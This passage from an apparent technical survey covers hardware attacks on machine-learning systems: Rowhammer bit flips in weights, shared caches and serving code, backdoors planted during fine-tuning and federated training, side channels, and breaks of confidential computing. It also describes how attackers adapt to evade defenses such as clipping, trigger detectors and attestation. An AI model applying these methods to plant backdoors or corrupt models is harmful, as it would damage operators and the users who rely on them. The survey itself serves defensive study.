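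The side effects were larger than the paper's description of "almost no or minor degradation" suggests. On a general trivia test, the 8-bit models scored 36 to 52 percent after the attack. The same models scored 61 to 71 percent after the team applied PrisonBreak's method with 50 flips. The undamaged models probably scored at least that well, so changing two answers lowered scores on other factual questions by roughly 20 percentage points.

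### Flips in a shared cache

When a language model reads a prompt, the server stores each token's attention keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Many requests to a service start with the same instructions from the operator, and the popular serving program vLLM keeps one copy of that part of the cache for all of them. vLLM never rewrites a finished block of the cache or checks whether it has changed.

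Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated single flips in such blocks, using a model with 8 billion weights. Depending on the bit, a flip changed 20 to 92 percent of the responses that used the block. Flips in the highest exponent bit usually produced gibberish, but responses almost always remained fluent after flips in 13 of the 16 bit positions. Requests with different opening instructions were unaffected. The effect didn't fade over the next 100 requests.

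An attacker wouldn't need to know the model's weights, but the simulation assumed they could flip a chosen bit position somewhere in the shared block, which nobody has yet demonstrated physically.

A changed response isn't necessarily wrong. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), Yamamoto and Matsuura scored the responses after simulated flips in the highest fraction bit:

| Task | Correct responses that changed | Changed responses that were wrong | Correct responses that became wrong |
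|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 2.3% | 0.29% |
| Difficult multiple choice | 64% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 59% | 0.31% |

A changed program can still be correct because the same task can be coded in many ways, but a change to the text of a trivia answer usually makes it a different answer. The multiple-choice figure overstates the harm from the flip, because processing the requests in different groups, which slightly changes the rounding, made 1.5 percent of those answers wrong without any flip.

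Nearly all the harm fell on questions that the model sometimes got wrong even without flipped bits when the team sampled several answers. To an operator, these errors would look like the model's usual mistakes. In a test where the instructions forbade medical advice, 11 of 30 flips led the model to refuse and then make a medical claim, though on only two of the test requests.

### Flips in the serving code

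Serving programs also hold code in memory. A model's calculations usually run as compiled, optimized programs on the GPU, while code on the CPU controls which program runs and when it is sent. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in this CPU code to reverse single yes-or-no decisions. The earlier FrameFlip attack targeted the code that performs the arithmetic, and GPUBreach later did the same on a GPU.

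Researchers ranked 36,861 decision points in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, by likely importance, then tested the highest-ranked ones and found 15 useful targets. They used Rowhammer to flip single bits in ordinary host memory while a GPU served four models. Some flips turned the output into gibberish. Others left the output correct but made each request take 97 to 125 times as long, because the CPU repeatedly used a valid but very slow way to run the model.

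This attacker needs to know which version of the serving software the victim runs, but nothing about the model. Several flips worked on more than one model. ECC on the GPU would not have helped, because the flipped bit was in the CPU's memory.

| What the flip corrupts | Requests affected | How long the corruption lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A weight | Potentially all | Until someone reloads a clean copy |
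| A shared cache block | Those that start with the same instructions | Until the server discards or recomputes the block |
| Serving code | All that reach the altered decision | Until someone reloads clean code |

### Limiting the damage

Some defenses are meant to keep extreme values from spreading. Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with ReLU6, which caps each output at 6, and the share of vulnerable weights in one image model fell from 47 to 3 percent. Such changes often require retraining the model from scratch.

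Coalson and colleagues tested defenses that don't require retraining the model under attack. Weight clipping forces each weight back into its layer's original range before the model generates a response. SafeDecoding uses a second, more cautious version of the model to influence which words are chosen, and Intention Analysis asks the model to consider the user's purpose before answering. The figures are averages over three models in simulated attacks. The last column gives results for an attacker who knew about the defense and chose the flips accordingly.

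| Defense | Harmful requests answered, no defense | With the defense | With the defense, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 87% | 10% | 70% |
| SafeDecoding | 89% | 42% | 86% |
| Intention Analysis | 89% | 8% | 89% |

Weight clipping fails against an informed attacker because a harmful flip doesn't have to produce an unusual value. The SBFA flips all stay within the normal range, so clipping would leave them in place.

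Another option is to keep weights away from weak memory cells. When Roy and colleagues did this on one DDR4 module, accuracy recovered to 91 percent and the attack success rate fell to what the trigger achieved alone. However, the operator can no longer store weights in memory pages (4-kilobyte blocks) that have weak cells, which made up between 7 and 61 percent of the pages on each of the three modules.

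Reloading the model removes flips in its weights, because the copy on disk is still correct. The new copy has to come from the disk itself, since operating systems often keep recently read files in memory and may return the same corrupted page. Reloading also destroys the evidence, so an investigator who reloads a suspicious model before examining it will find nothing wrong. Frequent reloading gives an attacker the repeated attempts that GPUHammer relied on.

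A checksum can detect changes of any size. The operator computes a short number from the correct data, computes it again later, and compares the two. This suits deployed weights because they should never change. With a strong checksum such as SHA-256, an attacker can't avoid detection by choosing smaller or more ordinary-looking flips.

Yamamoto and Matsuura built a checksum check for shared cache blocks. The server verifies a block before each reuse and recomputes it if the checksum doesn't match. The check caught all 120 simulated flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests. The server generated 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference within the normal variation. But the test server handled one request at a time, on a machine whose CPU and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, each check would have to copy about 2 megabytes per block from the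 GPU to the CPU, and many simultaneous requests would multiply the amount of copying. A flip just after a check could also affect one batch of requests. The developers of vLLM declined to add the check because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments.

The same experiment gives an estimate of how long it takes to check the weights. To generate one token for one user, the GPU has to read nearly every weight once. If memory speed is the limit in both cases, a full check takes about as long as generating one token, or 73 milliseconds on that machine. Checking once a minute would use about 0.12 percent of its time, and a corrupted weight could affect responses for about a minute before the check detected it.

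A checksum of the weights does not detect flips in the cache or the code. JITterFlip evaded two published defenses. FaR protects the weights, which the attack does not change, and LM-Fix looks for signs of corrupted inference, which are absent when the output is correct but slow. An operator could detect the slowdown by monitoring response times, and could also checksum the serving code. An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables could still alter a check that runs on the GPU, so the checking program and its reference values are safer on a separate machine.

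## Backdoors planted by flipping bits during training

Reloading a deployed model removes any flipped bits from its weights, but a flip during training may affect the saved file. Later updates adjust the other weights around the changed one, the run saves the result in its checkpoints, and the developer ships a model with a backdoor. Every copy of that model has the backdoor, and the attacker no longer needs access to the hardware.

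Most of these attacks target fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a published model further on a smaller dataset for a new task. For an image classifier, the developer usually replaces the last layer with one that has random starting weights, because the new task has different categories. The published model and the new data can both be clean, so inspecting them won't reveal the attack.

### What the attacker doesn't know

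An attacker who knows every weight of a deployed model can calculate the effect of each flip in advance. Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVenom*, describe three obstacles to doing this during fine-tuning:

- **Changing weights.** The attacker can't see the victim's current weights, so a bit chosen in advance may no longer have the expected value.
- **Transfer.** The attacker can fine-tune a local copy of the public model and search for useful flips there, but those flips must also work in the victim's copy, which has a different last layer.
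- **Forgetting.** A network tends to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something else, so further training may erase the backdoor.

The team demonstrated the difficulty with TBT and ProFlip, two attacks designed for deployed models. They chose the flips on a local copy and applied them at the end of the victim's fine-tuning, so no later training could erase the backdoor. On the local copies, 93 to 98 percent of images with the trigger produced the attacker's chosen class. On the victim's vision transformer, an image model with an architecture like a language model's, the attack success rate was about 2 percent. On a ResNet-18 it was 48 and 58 percent, but the triggers alone, without bit flips, achieved 51 and 45 percent. Only 51 to 60 percent of the chosen bits could still flip in the intended direction, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

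### Which bits stay predictable

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, which makes some bits predictable. In the 32-bit format FP32, 0.30 equals 2⁻² × 1.2, so its exponent field holds 125, or 01111101 in binary. Every value from 0.25 up to 0.5 has the same exponent field, so the exponent bits stay the same if fine-tuning moves the weight by 0.001. The fraction bits are much less stable because neighboring FP32 numbers in this range are only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A move of 0.001 passes over about 33,500 of them and unpredictably changes roughly the lowest 15 of the 23 fraction bits.

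| Exponent bit that flips in 0.30 | Direction | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 to 0 | 0.15 |
| Second-lowest | 0 to 1 | 1.2 |
| Third-lowest | 1 to 0 | 0.01875 |
| Highest | 0 to 1 | about 10³⁸ |

Cai and colleagues compared the bits of two models before and after fine-tuning. The fraction bits changed about half the time, while zeros in the highest exponent bit and the three lowest exponent bits rarely became ones. Flipping the highest exponent bit wrecks training, so their DeepVenom attack flips only the three lowest, which multiplies or divides the weight by 2, 4 or 16.

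Small updates also help the flip survive. If training moves a weight by only a few thousandths, it won't bring 1.2 back to 0.30.

Some weights are less predictable. A move from 0.1245 to 0.1255 crosses a power of two and changes the three lowest exponent bits. Very small weights can cross several powers of two in a move of that size. Vuillod, Hector and colleagues (2026), in *Model Poisoning Against Federated Model Adaptation with Chain of Bit-Flips*, call the reliance on predictable bits the stability assumption and point out that attacks on weights during training are feasible only if it holds.

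### Finding flips that work on the victim's copy

The attacker doesn't know the victim's last layer, so DeepVenom targets the layer before it. The attacker finds a few dozen neurons in that layer that respond most strongly to the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to output, then designs an image patch and a set of bit flips that together make those neurons respond strongly to any image with the patch. The victim's last layer will have learned to map that response to the target class, whatever its exact weights.

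Flips chosen on a single local copy may depend on quirks of that copy, so the team fine-tuned five copies with different random last layers and chose flips that were possible in all five and worked well on average. This raised the success rate on the victim's model by an average of 12 percent compared with using one copy.

The attacker was assumed to know the public model and the victim's task and to have 5 percent of the victim's training data. The table gives averages over ten fine-tuning runs for each model.

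| Model and task | Flips | Success with trigger alone | Success with trigger and flips | Accuracy without and with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, traffic signs | 19 | 18.0% | 98.8% | 99.8%, 99.8% |
| ResNet-18, common objects | 15 | 46.6% | 97.8% | 80.3%, 80.2% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 11 | 53.5% | 95.8% | 92.1%, 92.1% |
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 49 | 58.6% | 99.8% | 98.4%, 98.3% |
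| Vision transformer, 100 kinds of object | 47 | 1.5% | 97.0% | 85.8%, 85.5% |

The average success rate was 97.8 percent, and accuracy on normal images fell by 0.1 percentage points. For the three ResNets, the patch covered almost a tenth of the image and achieved about half of the success without the bit flips. The vision transformer gives the clearest evidence that the flips matter, because its much smaller patch did almost nothing without them.

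The fine-tuning ran on CPUs, with the weights in ordinary main memory. The team used Rowhammer to flip the bits on one computer with DDR3 memory and another with DDR4, and more than 99 percent of the intended flips worked. They had to flip bits in the lasting copy of the weights, because PyTorch resets its temporary working memory at every step.

The attack's success depended heavily on how much of the victim's data the attacker had. With 2 percent of the data instead of 5, the success rate fell to 87 percent on the ResNet-18 trained on common objects and 65 percent on the vision transformer. With 1 percent, it fell to 48 and 40 percent.

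### Attacking without knowing the task

*WBP* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for the attacker to know what the victim is training the model to do. The attacker has only the public model and 256 images from ImageNet, the large dataset that model was trained on. Because the attacker doesn't know the victim's categories, they can't choose a target class and try only to make the model give wrong answers.

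WBP looks for a patch and a set of flips that push the model's internal representation of triggered images as far as possible from that of clean ones. It measures the distance between the two groups by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(c, c′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(c, t)

Here *c* and *c′* are representations of clean images, *t* and *t′* are representations of triggered images, and *k* is a similarity score that is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for very different ones. If the trigger has no effect, the terms cancel and the distance is zero. The distance grows as the two groups become less similar and as the images within each group become more alike.

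The team tested six image models on four tasks each. With an average of 50 bit flips, the models gave wrong answers for 99.6 percent of triggered images, and accuracy on normal images fell by 0.2 percentage points. Removing the least useful flips cut the average to 26, with a minimum of 11 for ResNet-18, and the attack's success rate was still 99.3 percent.

For comparison, the researchers adapted an older method designed to give all triggered images one fixed representation. In a separate test on four models, this method succeeded on 23 percent of triggered images with 500 bit flips, while the reduced version of WBP succeeded on 98 percent with about 26.

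WBP's success rates aren't directly comparable with DeepVenom's, because any wrong answer counts as a success for WBP. Its hardware evidence is also weaker. The WBP team mapped weak cells in DDR4 memory and describes using Rowhammer to flip the bits, but gives no success rate for physical flips.

### Keeping the backdoor from fading

One round of bit flips wasn't always enough to keep the backdoor effective during fine-tuning. When Cai and colleagues applied only DeepVenom's first group of flips and let fine-tuning continue, the attack's success rate fell to 51.5 percent on VGG16 and 36.5 percent on ResNet-50.

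A backdoor can fade as training proceeds, so DeepVenom keeps adding flips. The attacker tests local copies of the model every 100 steps and searches for more flips whenever the backdoor's success rate in them falls below 97 percent. The first round needs the most flips, up to 20, and later rounds often need only one or two. The attacker doesn't test the victim's model during the attack, because its backdoor fades and recovers at about the same times as in the local copies.

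Backdoors built up this way were hard to remove with more training. Ten extra passes through the data for ResNet-18, and one for the vision transformer, lowered the attack's success rate by at most 1.3 percentage points. In the WBP experiments, fine-tuning four models for 50,000 steps instead of 5,000 still left an average success rate of 97.5 percent. Clean data never contain the trigger, so the loss doesn't directly penalize the backdoor, which fades only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

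Larger changes to the weights can weaken DeepVenom's backdoor. For the ResNet-18 that recognized house numbers, the attack's success rate with the Adam optimizer was 97.7 percent at the lowest learning rate tested and 77.1 percent at the highest, five times larger. With a different optimizer, the success rate fell as low as 58 percent, close to what the trigger achieved alone in the main experiment. The attacker had prepared all the flips using one learning rate and couldn't adjust them to the victim's settings.

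### Corrupting calculations instead of weights

An attacker doesn't need to predict the weights if they can corrupt the calculations that training uses to update them. *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) simulates an attacker who skips an instruction in ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so that chosen neurons always output zero. The attacker does this only for some images of one class, such as the digit 8, and the network learns to associate those zeros with that class.

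After training, the attacker needs an image that makes the same neurons output zero without a fault. For a neuron in the first layer with weights *w* and bias *b* (a constant the neuron adds), the image *x* must satisfy

w · x + b ≤ 0

Many images satisfy this condition for all the chosen neurons, so the attacker can pick one that looks like an unrelated icon. The attacker must first learn those neurons' weights in the finished model.

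The team trained small networks from scratch to recognize handwritten digits and corrupted the calculations for half of the target digit's training images. When the attack covered at least 25 of the 128 neurons in the first layer, the networks classified 60 to 100 percent of the crafted images as the chosen digit. Accuracy on normal images stayed between 96.9 and 98 percent, compared with about 97.3 percent without faults. Breier and colleagues note that retraining the network without faults would prevent the attacker from fooling it.

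Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022), in *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory*, simulated bit flips in stored activations. Their attack succeeded on nearly 100 percent of triggered images across five combinations of model and dataset. Activations last only one step, so the attacker has to keep causing flips throughout training, but on VGG16 faults in one batch out of ten were enough.

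In *DeepBaR*, Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues (2024) extended the skipped-instruction attack to large image models fine-tuned on ImageNet. They simulated faults that set a whole layer's output to zero for 90 percent of the target class's training images. They then gradually altered each test image until it made that layer's output nearly zero. The table gives results for faults in a late layer, where the attack worked best.

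| Model | Passes through the data | Success rate | Success with confidence above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1 | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 97.9% | 90.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | 88.9% | 0% |

None of the DenseNet-121 results reached 10 percent confidence, which is a low threshold for a model that chooses among 1,000 classes. An operator who rejected answers below that threshold would have stopped all of them. Faults in an early layer of VGG-19 succeeded only 7 percent of the time.

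Martínez-Mejía and colleagues report a higher success rate for DeepBaR than was reported for DeepVenom, but the two attacks used different models and tasks. DeepVenom's attacker can put the same patch on any image, while DeepBaR's must adjust each image separately using the finished model's weights. The reported success rates also don't measure how often the same altered images would fool a model trained without faults, so some of the success may come from the image changes alone.

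The skipped-instruction attacks are also hard to time. A training batch normally mixes classes, so the attacker would have to corrupt the calculations for some images in a batch but not others. Neither FooBaR nor DeepBaR demonstrated this on hardware.

### When several machines share the training

Later work has applied these ideas to federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on their own data and a server averages their changes. Averaging weakens a flip on one machine. Suppose five participants hold a weight of 0.064, and a flip on one machine multiplies it by 16 to give 1.024. Ignoring normal training changes, the new shared weight is

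(4 × 0.064 + 1.024) / 5 = 0.256

This is only four times the original. When Vuillod and colleagues simulated WBP's method in this setting, the backdoor did not take hold.

They then spread the change to each weight over several rounds, moving the shared value gradually toward the target. This took nearly five times as many flips, between 165 and 202 depending on the model, but never more than ten in one round. By round 100, all three image models tested gave wrong answers for more than 80 percent of triggered images. The backdoor in ResNet-18 remained effective after more than 1,000 rounds. In the vision transformer, it lasted at least 500 rounds on one task but faded after about 300 on two others.

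Data-parallel training on GPUs averages gradients, not weights, so a flipped weight in one GPU's copy would go directly into the finished model only if the run saved its checkpoint from that copy. In fully sharded training, the flipped weight would be copied unchanged to every GPU. None of these studies tested either setup.

### How far the results reach

DeepVenom shows that the complete attack can work on real hardware, but only for image models fine-tuned on a CPU from a known public model. The paper also tests two models on an NVIDIA A40 GPU, using software to change the bits, and reports success rates within 1.4 percentage points of the CPU results. A GPU's arithmetic therefore doesn't prevent the backdoor, but the test doesn't show that an attacker could flip the necessary bits in GPU memory.

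Researchers have since flipped bits in the memory of several NVIDIA cards, which makes a GPU version more plausible than it was in 2024. There still appears to be no published attack that plants a backdoor by physically flipping bits in GPU memory during training. *BridgeHammer* (2026) attacks memory shared by a CPU and an integrated GPU, but it targets a model already in use.

No one appears to have published a demonstration on a large language model either. The largest model in the DeepVenom and WBP experiments had 138 million weights, and Vuillod and colleagues leave language models to future work. Many language-model training runs keep two copies of each weight, and a flip would have to hit the 32-bit master copy to cause a lasting change.

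Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from random starting weights, would be harder to attack by flipping bits in the weights. The attacker usually doesn't know the starting weights, and they change far more than during fine-tuning, so a local copy would not match the real weights well. FooBaR attacked networks trained from scratch, but the networks were tiny and the faults were simulated. No comparable result appears to exist for pretraining a large model.

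Even for fine-tuning, the conditions for the attack are hard to meet. The conference reviewers who accepted the DeepVenom paper noted that an attacker may struggle to share the victim's machine, obtain some of the training data and follow the training's progress. Precise timing matters less than access to the machine and the data. On VGG16, starting the attack at any point in the first 90 percent of fine-tuning changed the success rate by less than 2 percentage points.

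### Defenses for weights that keep changing

The stored checksums that protect deployed weights don't work during training. The optimizer changes the weights at every step, so a stored checksum soon stops matching even on healthy hardware. A checksum taken when training ends doesn't help either, because it is computed from weights that already contain the backdoor.

The software could instead compute a checksum right after each update and verify it just before the next use, since nothing should change the weights in between. This would catch many flips in stored weights, but it would require reading all the weights again at every step. It wouldn't catch FooBaR or DeepBaR, because in those attacks the optimizer writes the bad weights after a corrupted calculation.

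Cai and colleagues tested weight clipping, which limits the range of weights, during fine-tuning. On VGG16, it reduced DeepVenom's effect to about what the trigger achieved alone. An attacker who knew about the clipping could still choose bit flips that worked within the limits, but needed about three times as many flips.

| Model | No defense | Range limit | Range limit, attacker adapts | Flips before and after adapting |
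|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98.8% | 17.7% | 91.3% | 19, 52 |
| ResNet-18 | 97.8% | 61.7% | 92.2% | 15, 46 |

The developer could protect the most important weights with an error-correcting code in software or keep them in hardware-protected memory. In the WBP experiments, protecting the 1,000 most critical weights reduced the attack's success rate to 3.9 percent on ResNet-18 and 1.8 percent on DenseNet-121. On VGG16 and EfficientNet, the rate fell by only about 30 percent. The test assumed that the protection reversed every flip in those weights.

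Vuillod and colleagues recommend the highest learning rate that suits the system, because larger updates make bits less predictable and erase backdoors faster. In their tests, the attack usually failed at a rate of 0.01 and disturbed normal training enough to be noticeable. But high learning rates can make accidental hardware errors more harmful, as the experiments on 12 faulty machines showed for a language model, so a developer would have to weigh the risk of a rare attack against that of a more common fault.

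In federated learning, the server can clip each participant's update to a maximum size. A strict limit stopped the basic attack in simulation. An adapted version got around most of the limits, but it needed about four times as many bit flips, including several in the same weight within one round. Vuillod and colleagues consider that unrealistic with Rowhammer.

Running an instruction two or three times can reveal that one run was skipped. Breier and colleagues point out that this is practical for encryption, which takes few operations, but adds an enormous amount of computation for a whole neural network.

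Some tools examine the finished model and try to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from its behavior. Neural Cleanse detected only 7.1 percent of the WBP backdoors in VGG16 models. K-Arm flagged three of four backdoored models but identified the wrong target class for two of them. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger tied to a particular class, but a WBP attacker never chooses a target class.

To detect skipped-instruction attacks, Breier and colleagues suggest that developers craft fooling images and check whether the model assigns many of them to one class with high confidence. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues retrained a backdoored VGG-19 on 1,000 such images with correct labels, which cut the attack's success rate to about 5 percent. They made the images with the attacker's own method and knew which layer the faults had hit. A developer who only suspects an attack would have to guess the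 layer or try many of them.

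## Side channels and isolation on shared machines

Most of the attacks described so far need information the victim wouldn't knowingly provide. OneFlip's attacker needs the model's weights, and DeepVenom's needs to know which public model the victim is fine-tuning. A Rowhammer attacker needs to know which addresses lie close together in the memory chips. An attacker on the same machine can learn some of this through side channels, which leak information through timing, power, cache use or other physical effects of a computation. The leak doesn't change the victim's memory, but it can help an attacker decide which bits to flip and when.

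GPUHammer relied on a side channel, using small differences in access time to find addresses in the same memory bank. DeepVenom uses one to time its bit flips. It assumes an attacker who has no special privileges and no control over the victim's learning rate or training time, but who can detect roughly when a fine-tuning step begins by observing the CPU cache that both programs use. This is accurate enough because the attack doesn't require an exact count of steps.

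### What side channels have recovered

A CPU keeps recently used data in a small, fast cache. In one common attack, the attacker fills part of a shared cache with their own data, waits, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means another program has pushed the data out. By repeating this many times, the attacker can learn when the victim runs a particular routine.

Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020) applied such attacks to matrix multiplication in *Cache Telepathy*. The multiplication routine splits large matrices into tiles, so the number of times it repeats each stage reveals the matrices' sizes, which in turn reveal the model's layers. For the image model VGG, running on one widely used mathematics library, the attack narrowed the possible structures to 16. The attack doesn't reveal the weights, but an attacker who recognizes a public model by its structure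 can download them.

GPUs leak information through contention, the slowdown one program causes another when they share hardware. In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Wei, Zhang and colleagues ran a spy program that took turns on a GPU with a victim's training job. The delays when the GPU switched between the two programs revealed the types of layers in the victim's model and some of their settings.

Power use can reveal more, but usually only to someone close to the chip. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) held a probe near a microcontroller and recorded its electromagnetic emissions, which vary with its power use. They used the recordings to reconstruct a small digit-recognition network. Their copy scored 98.15 percent, and the original scored 98.16 percent. A data-center GPU runs thousands of calculations at once, which makes individual weights much harder to pick out. But its total power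 use still varies with its workload, so a power reading could plausibly show when each training step starts.

Rowhammer can also leak data, because whether a cell flips depends partly on the bits stored in neighboring rows. In *DeepSteal* (2022), Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues used this effect to recover some bits of a model's weights. They then trained a substitute model that agreed with the recovered bits and reached more than 90 percent accuracy on a standard set of small images.

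Many side channels are too slow to copy a large model. The Hacker News' *hardware security* page describes a 2026 attack on Cloudflare's cloud service that read another program's memory at up to 12 bits per second. At that rate:

a 64-bit memory address: 64 ÷ 12 ≈ 5 seconds

8 billion 16-bit weights: 128 billion ÷ 12 ≈ 10.7 billion seconds ≈ 340 years

An attacker can therefore use a slow channel to find out where data sits, but would need another way to get the weights.

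### LeftoverLocals

Some GPUs leaked far more because they didn't clear their local memory between programs. Local memory is a small on-chip memory in each processing block of a GPU, which a kernel uses for temporary results. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits found that on some GPUs a new kernel could read what another user's kernel had left there. The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but the researchers did not find it on NVIDIA's.

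An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 MB each time it ran a kernel, or about 181 MB for one query to a language model with 7 billion weights. The spy program looked for the numbers entering the model's last layer. Since the model was public, the attacker could repeat that layer's calculation and reconstruct the response the other user was receiving.

LeftoverLocals only lets an attacker read data, so it can't corrupt a model by itself. But an attacker can use it to identify the model, and many bit-flip attacks start from that information. The fix is to clear local memory between kernels, which reduces speed somewhat.

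### Three ways to divide the hardware

The risk from side channels and bit flips depends on what tenants (a cloud's customers) share. Time-slicing, which GPUHammer assumed, separates them least. Hardware partitioning, available on data-center GPUs such as the A100 and H100, gives each tenant its own processing blocks and portions of the cache and memory. NVIDIA calls this Multi-Instance GPU. A tenant can also rent the entire machine.

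| Arrangement | Separate for each tenant | Still shared |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Virtual addresses | Processing blocks in turn, caches, memory banks, power and cooling |
| Hardware partitioning | Processing blocks, most of the cache, GPU memory | Some address-translation hardware, the connection to the host, power and cooling |
| Whole machine | CPUs, GPUs and all their memory | The data center's network, storage and power, and the provider's management software |

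Partitioning doesn't remove every side channel. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), Zhang, Allen and colleagues found that partitions on an A100 shared a cache of recent address translations, and used it to send messages from one partition to another. This method requires a cooperating program in each partition, so it is weaker evidence of danger than an attack that spies on an unsuspecting victim.

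Renting a whole machine removes the other tenants but not all untrusted programs, so GPUThor advises operators to restrict untrusted code as well as to avoid sharing GPUs between tenants. The customer also still has to trust the provider, whose software and staff control the machine.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect cloud customers from their provider. Normally the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can read and change all of their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt each protected virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't obtain, and limit how the hypervisor can rearrange that memory.

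The customer also needs evidence that the protection is on. This comes from remote attestation, which works as follows:

1. When the virtual machine starts, trusted firmware computes a fingerprint of its initial software, called the launch measurement.
2. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a secret key that only genuine hardware should have.
3. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one, and only then sends data.

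Attestation shows which software started on what kind of processor. It does not test whether the processor multiplies correctly, so a defective chip with intact firmware would pass.

NVIDIA extended confidential computing to GPUs with the H100. A protected virtual machine checks a signed report from the GPU before using the GPU. Data then travels between the CPU and GPU encrypted, with a code that reveals any change made on the way. The H100 doesn't encrypt its HBM. NVIDIA relies on hardware access controls to keep other software out, and on the memory chips being inside the GPU package, where an intruder can't easily attach a device. A flipped bit in a weight stored in HBM therefore has the same effect as it would without confidential computing.

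### Why encryption doesn't keep data correct

Encryption hides data but doesn't by itself reveal that someone has changed it. The memory encryption in these CPUs works on blocks of 16 bytes, enough for eight bfloat16 weights. If one bit of a stored block flips, the block still decrypts, but to effectively random bytes.

Suppose all eight weights were smaller than 1, as is typical. A random bfloat16 number has a magnitude of at least 2 whenever its highest exponent bit is 1, which happens half the time, so the chance that all eight random numbers stay below 2 is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. Without encryption, a single flip can make a weight that large only if it hits the highest exponent bit of one of the eight weights, and those make up 8 of the block's 128 bits.

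| Effect of one random flip in the block | Without encryption | With encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | One | Almost always all eight |
| Chance that at least one weight reaches 2 or more | 6.25% | 99.6% |
| Chance of infinity or NaN | 0 | 3.1% |
| Can an attacker predict the new value? | Yes | No |

Encryption thus makes a random flip much more likely to wreck a model, while it prevents the exact changes that a backdoor such as OneFlip needs. (ECC may repair the flip before decryption, so these figures apply to flips that get past it.)

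An authentication tag would reveal the change. The processor computes this short code from the data and a secret key, stores it with the block, and checks it at every read. TDX offers this check as an option called cryptographic integrity. Its default mode, called logical integrity, does not use a tag.

Even a valid tag doesn't guarantee that data is current, because an attacker can restore an old block together with its old tag. Preventing this requires freshness, a guarantee that each read returns the latest value written. The processor could provide it by keeping a protected record of block versions. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues explain in *DDRop* (2026) that TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of Intel's older SGX technology omit freshness to support large cloud workloads.

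Replaying one weight would usually be harmless to training, since it only undoes a recent update. Replaying a whole block of optimizer state from thousands of steps earlier could do more damage, although no one appears to have tested this. The greater danger is that an attacker replays data that controls access to memory.

### Devices on the memory bus

Several teams have exploited these gaps with an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between a memory module and its socket. All four attacks below also require control of the server's system software.

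| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Approximate cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | $1,000 | Recovers SGX's attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | €50 | Corrupts or replays memory protected by SGX or SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | $1,000 | Recovers keys from TDX and SEV-SNP |
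| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 in parts | Takes control of memory protected by TDX |

WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory, and they work because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted block. According to Intel (2025), the WireTap researchers used this to build a dictionary that matches encrypted blocks to their contents, which is practical when the data can take only a few values. They could then work out secret keys from the blocks they saw the processor use.

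A stolen attestation key threatens integrity because an attacker can use it to sign false reports. According to The Hacker News (2025), TEE.fail used stolen keys to bypass NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing and run AI workloads without any protection. A customer could therefore send a model to a machine that had passed every check, and the provider's software could still change the weights.

DDRop, an attack disclosed in September 2026, uses an interposer to change what memory contains. The interposer makes the memory module reject a chosen write, then blocks the module's error report from reaching the processor. The old data stays in place and decrypts normally. The interposer runs at full DDR5 speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

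On TDX, DDRop attacks page tables, the same kind of structure that GPUBreach corrupts on a GPU. Trusted firmware first fills each new page table with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the table keeps data that the attacker left there earlier. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server's memory.

The team put that access to two uses. In the first, they overwrote the setting that controls a victim machine's debug mode. They didn't have the victim's key, so whatever they wrote decrypted to random bits, which gave each attempt a 50 percent chance of switching debug mode on. At least one of five attempts would succeed about 97 percent of the time. They could then copy the victim's memory in readable form and put the original encrypted settings back. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*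 (2026) notes that the researchers demonstrated this only in TDX's default mode.

In the second, they replaced the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a trusted one. The processor signed the false measurement, so the machine passed attestation. The attack also works in the stronger cryptographic integrity mode, because the attacker changes only data encrypted with their own machine's key. A customer who uploaded a training job to such a machine would have no reason to suspect that its software could alter the result.

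None of these teams attacked a training run. The devices reach only host memory in sockets, not HBM inside a GPU package. But host memory holds the training data, the code that directs the GPUs, and any optimizer state moved there to free GPU memory.

### Whether physical attacks count

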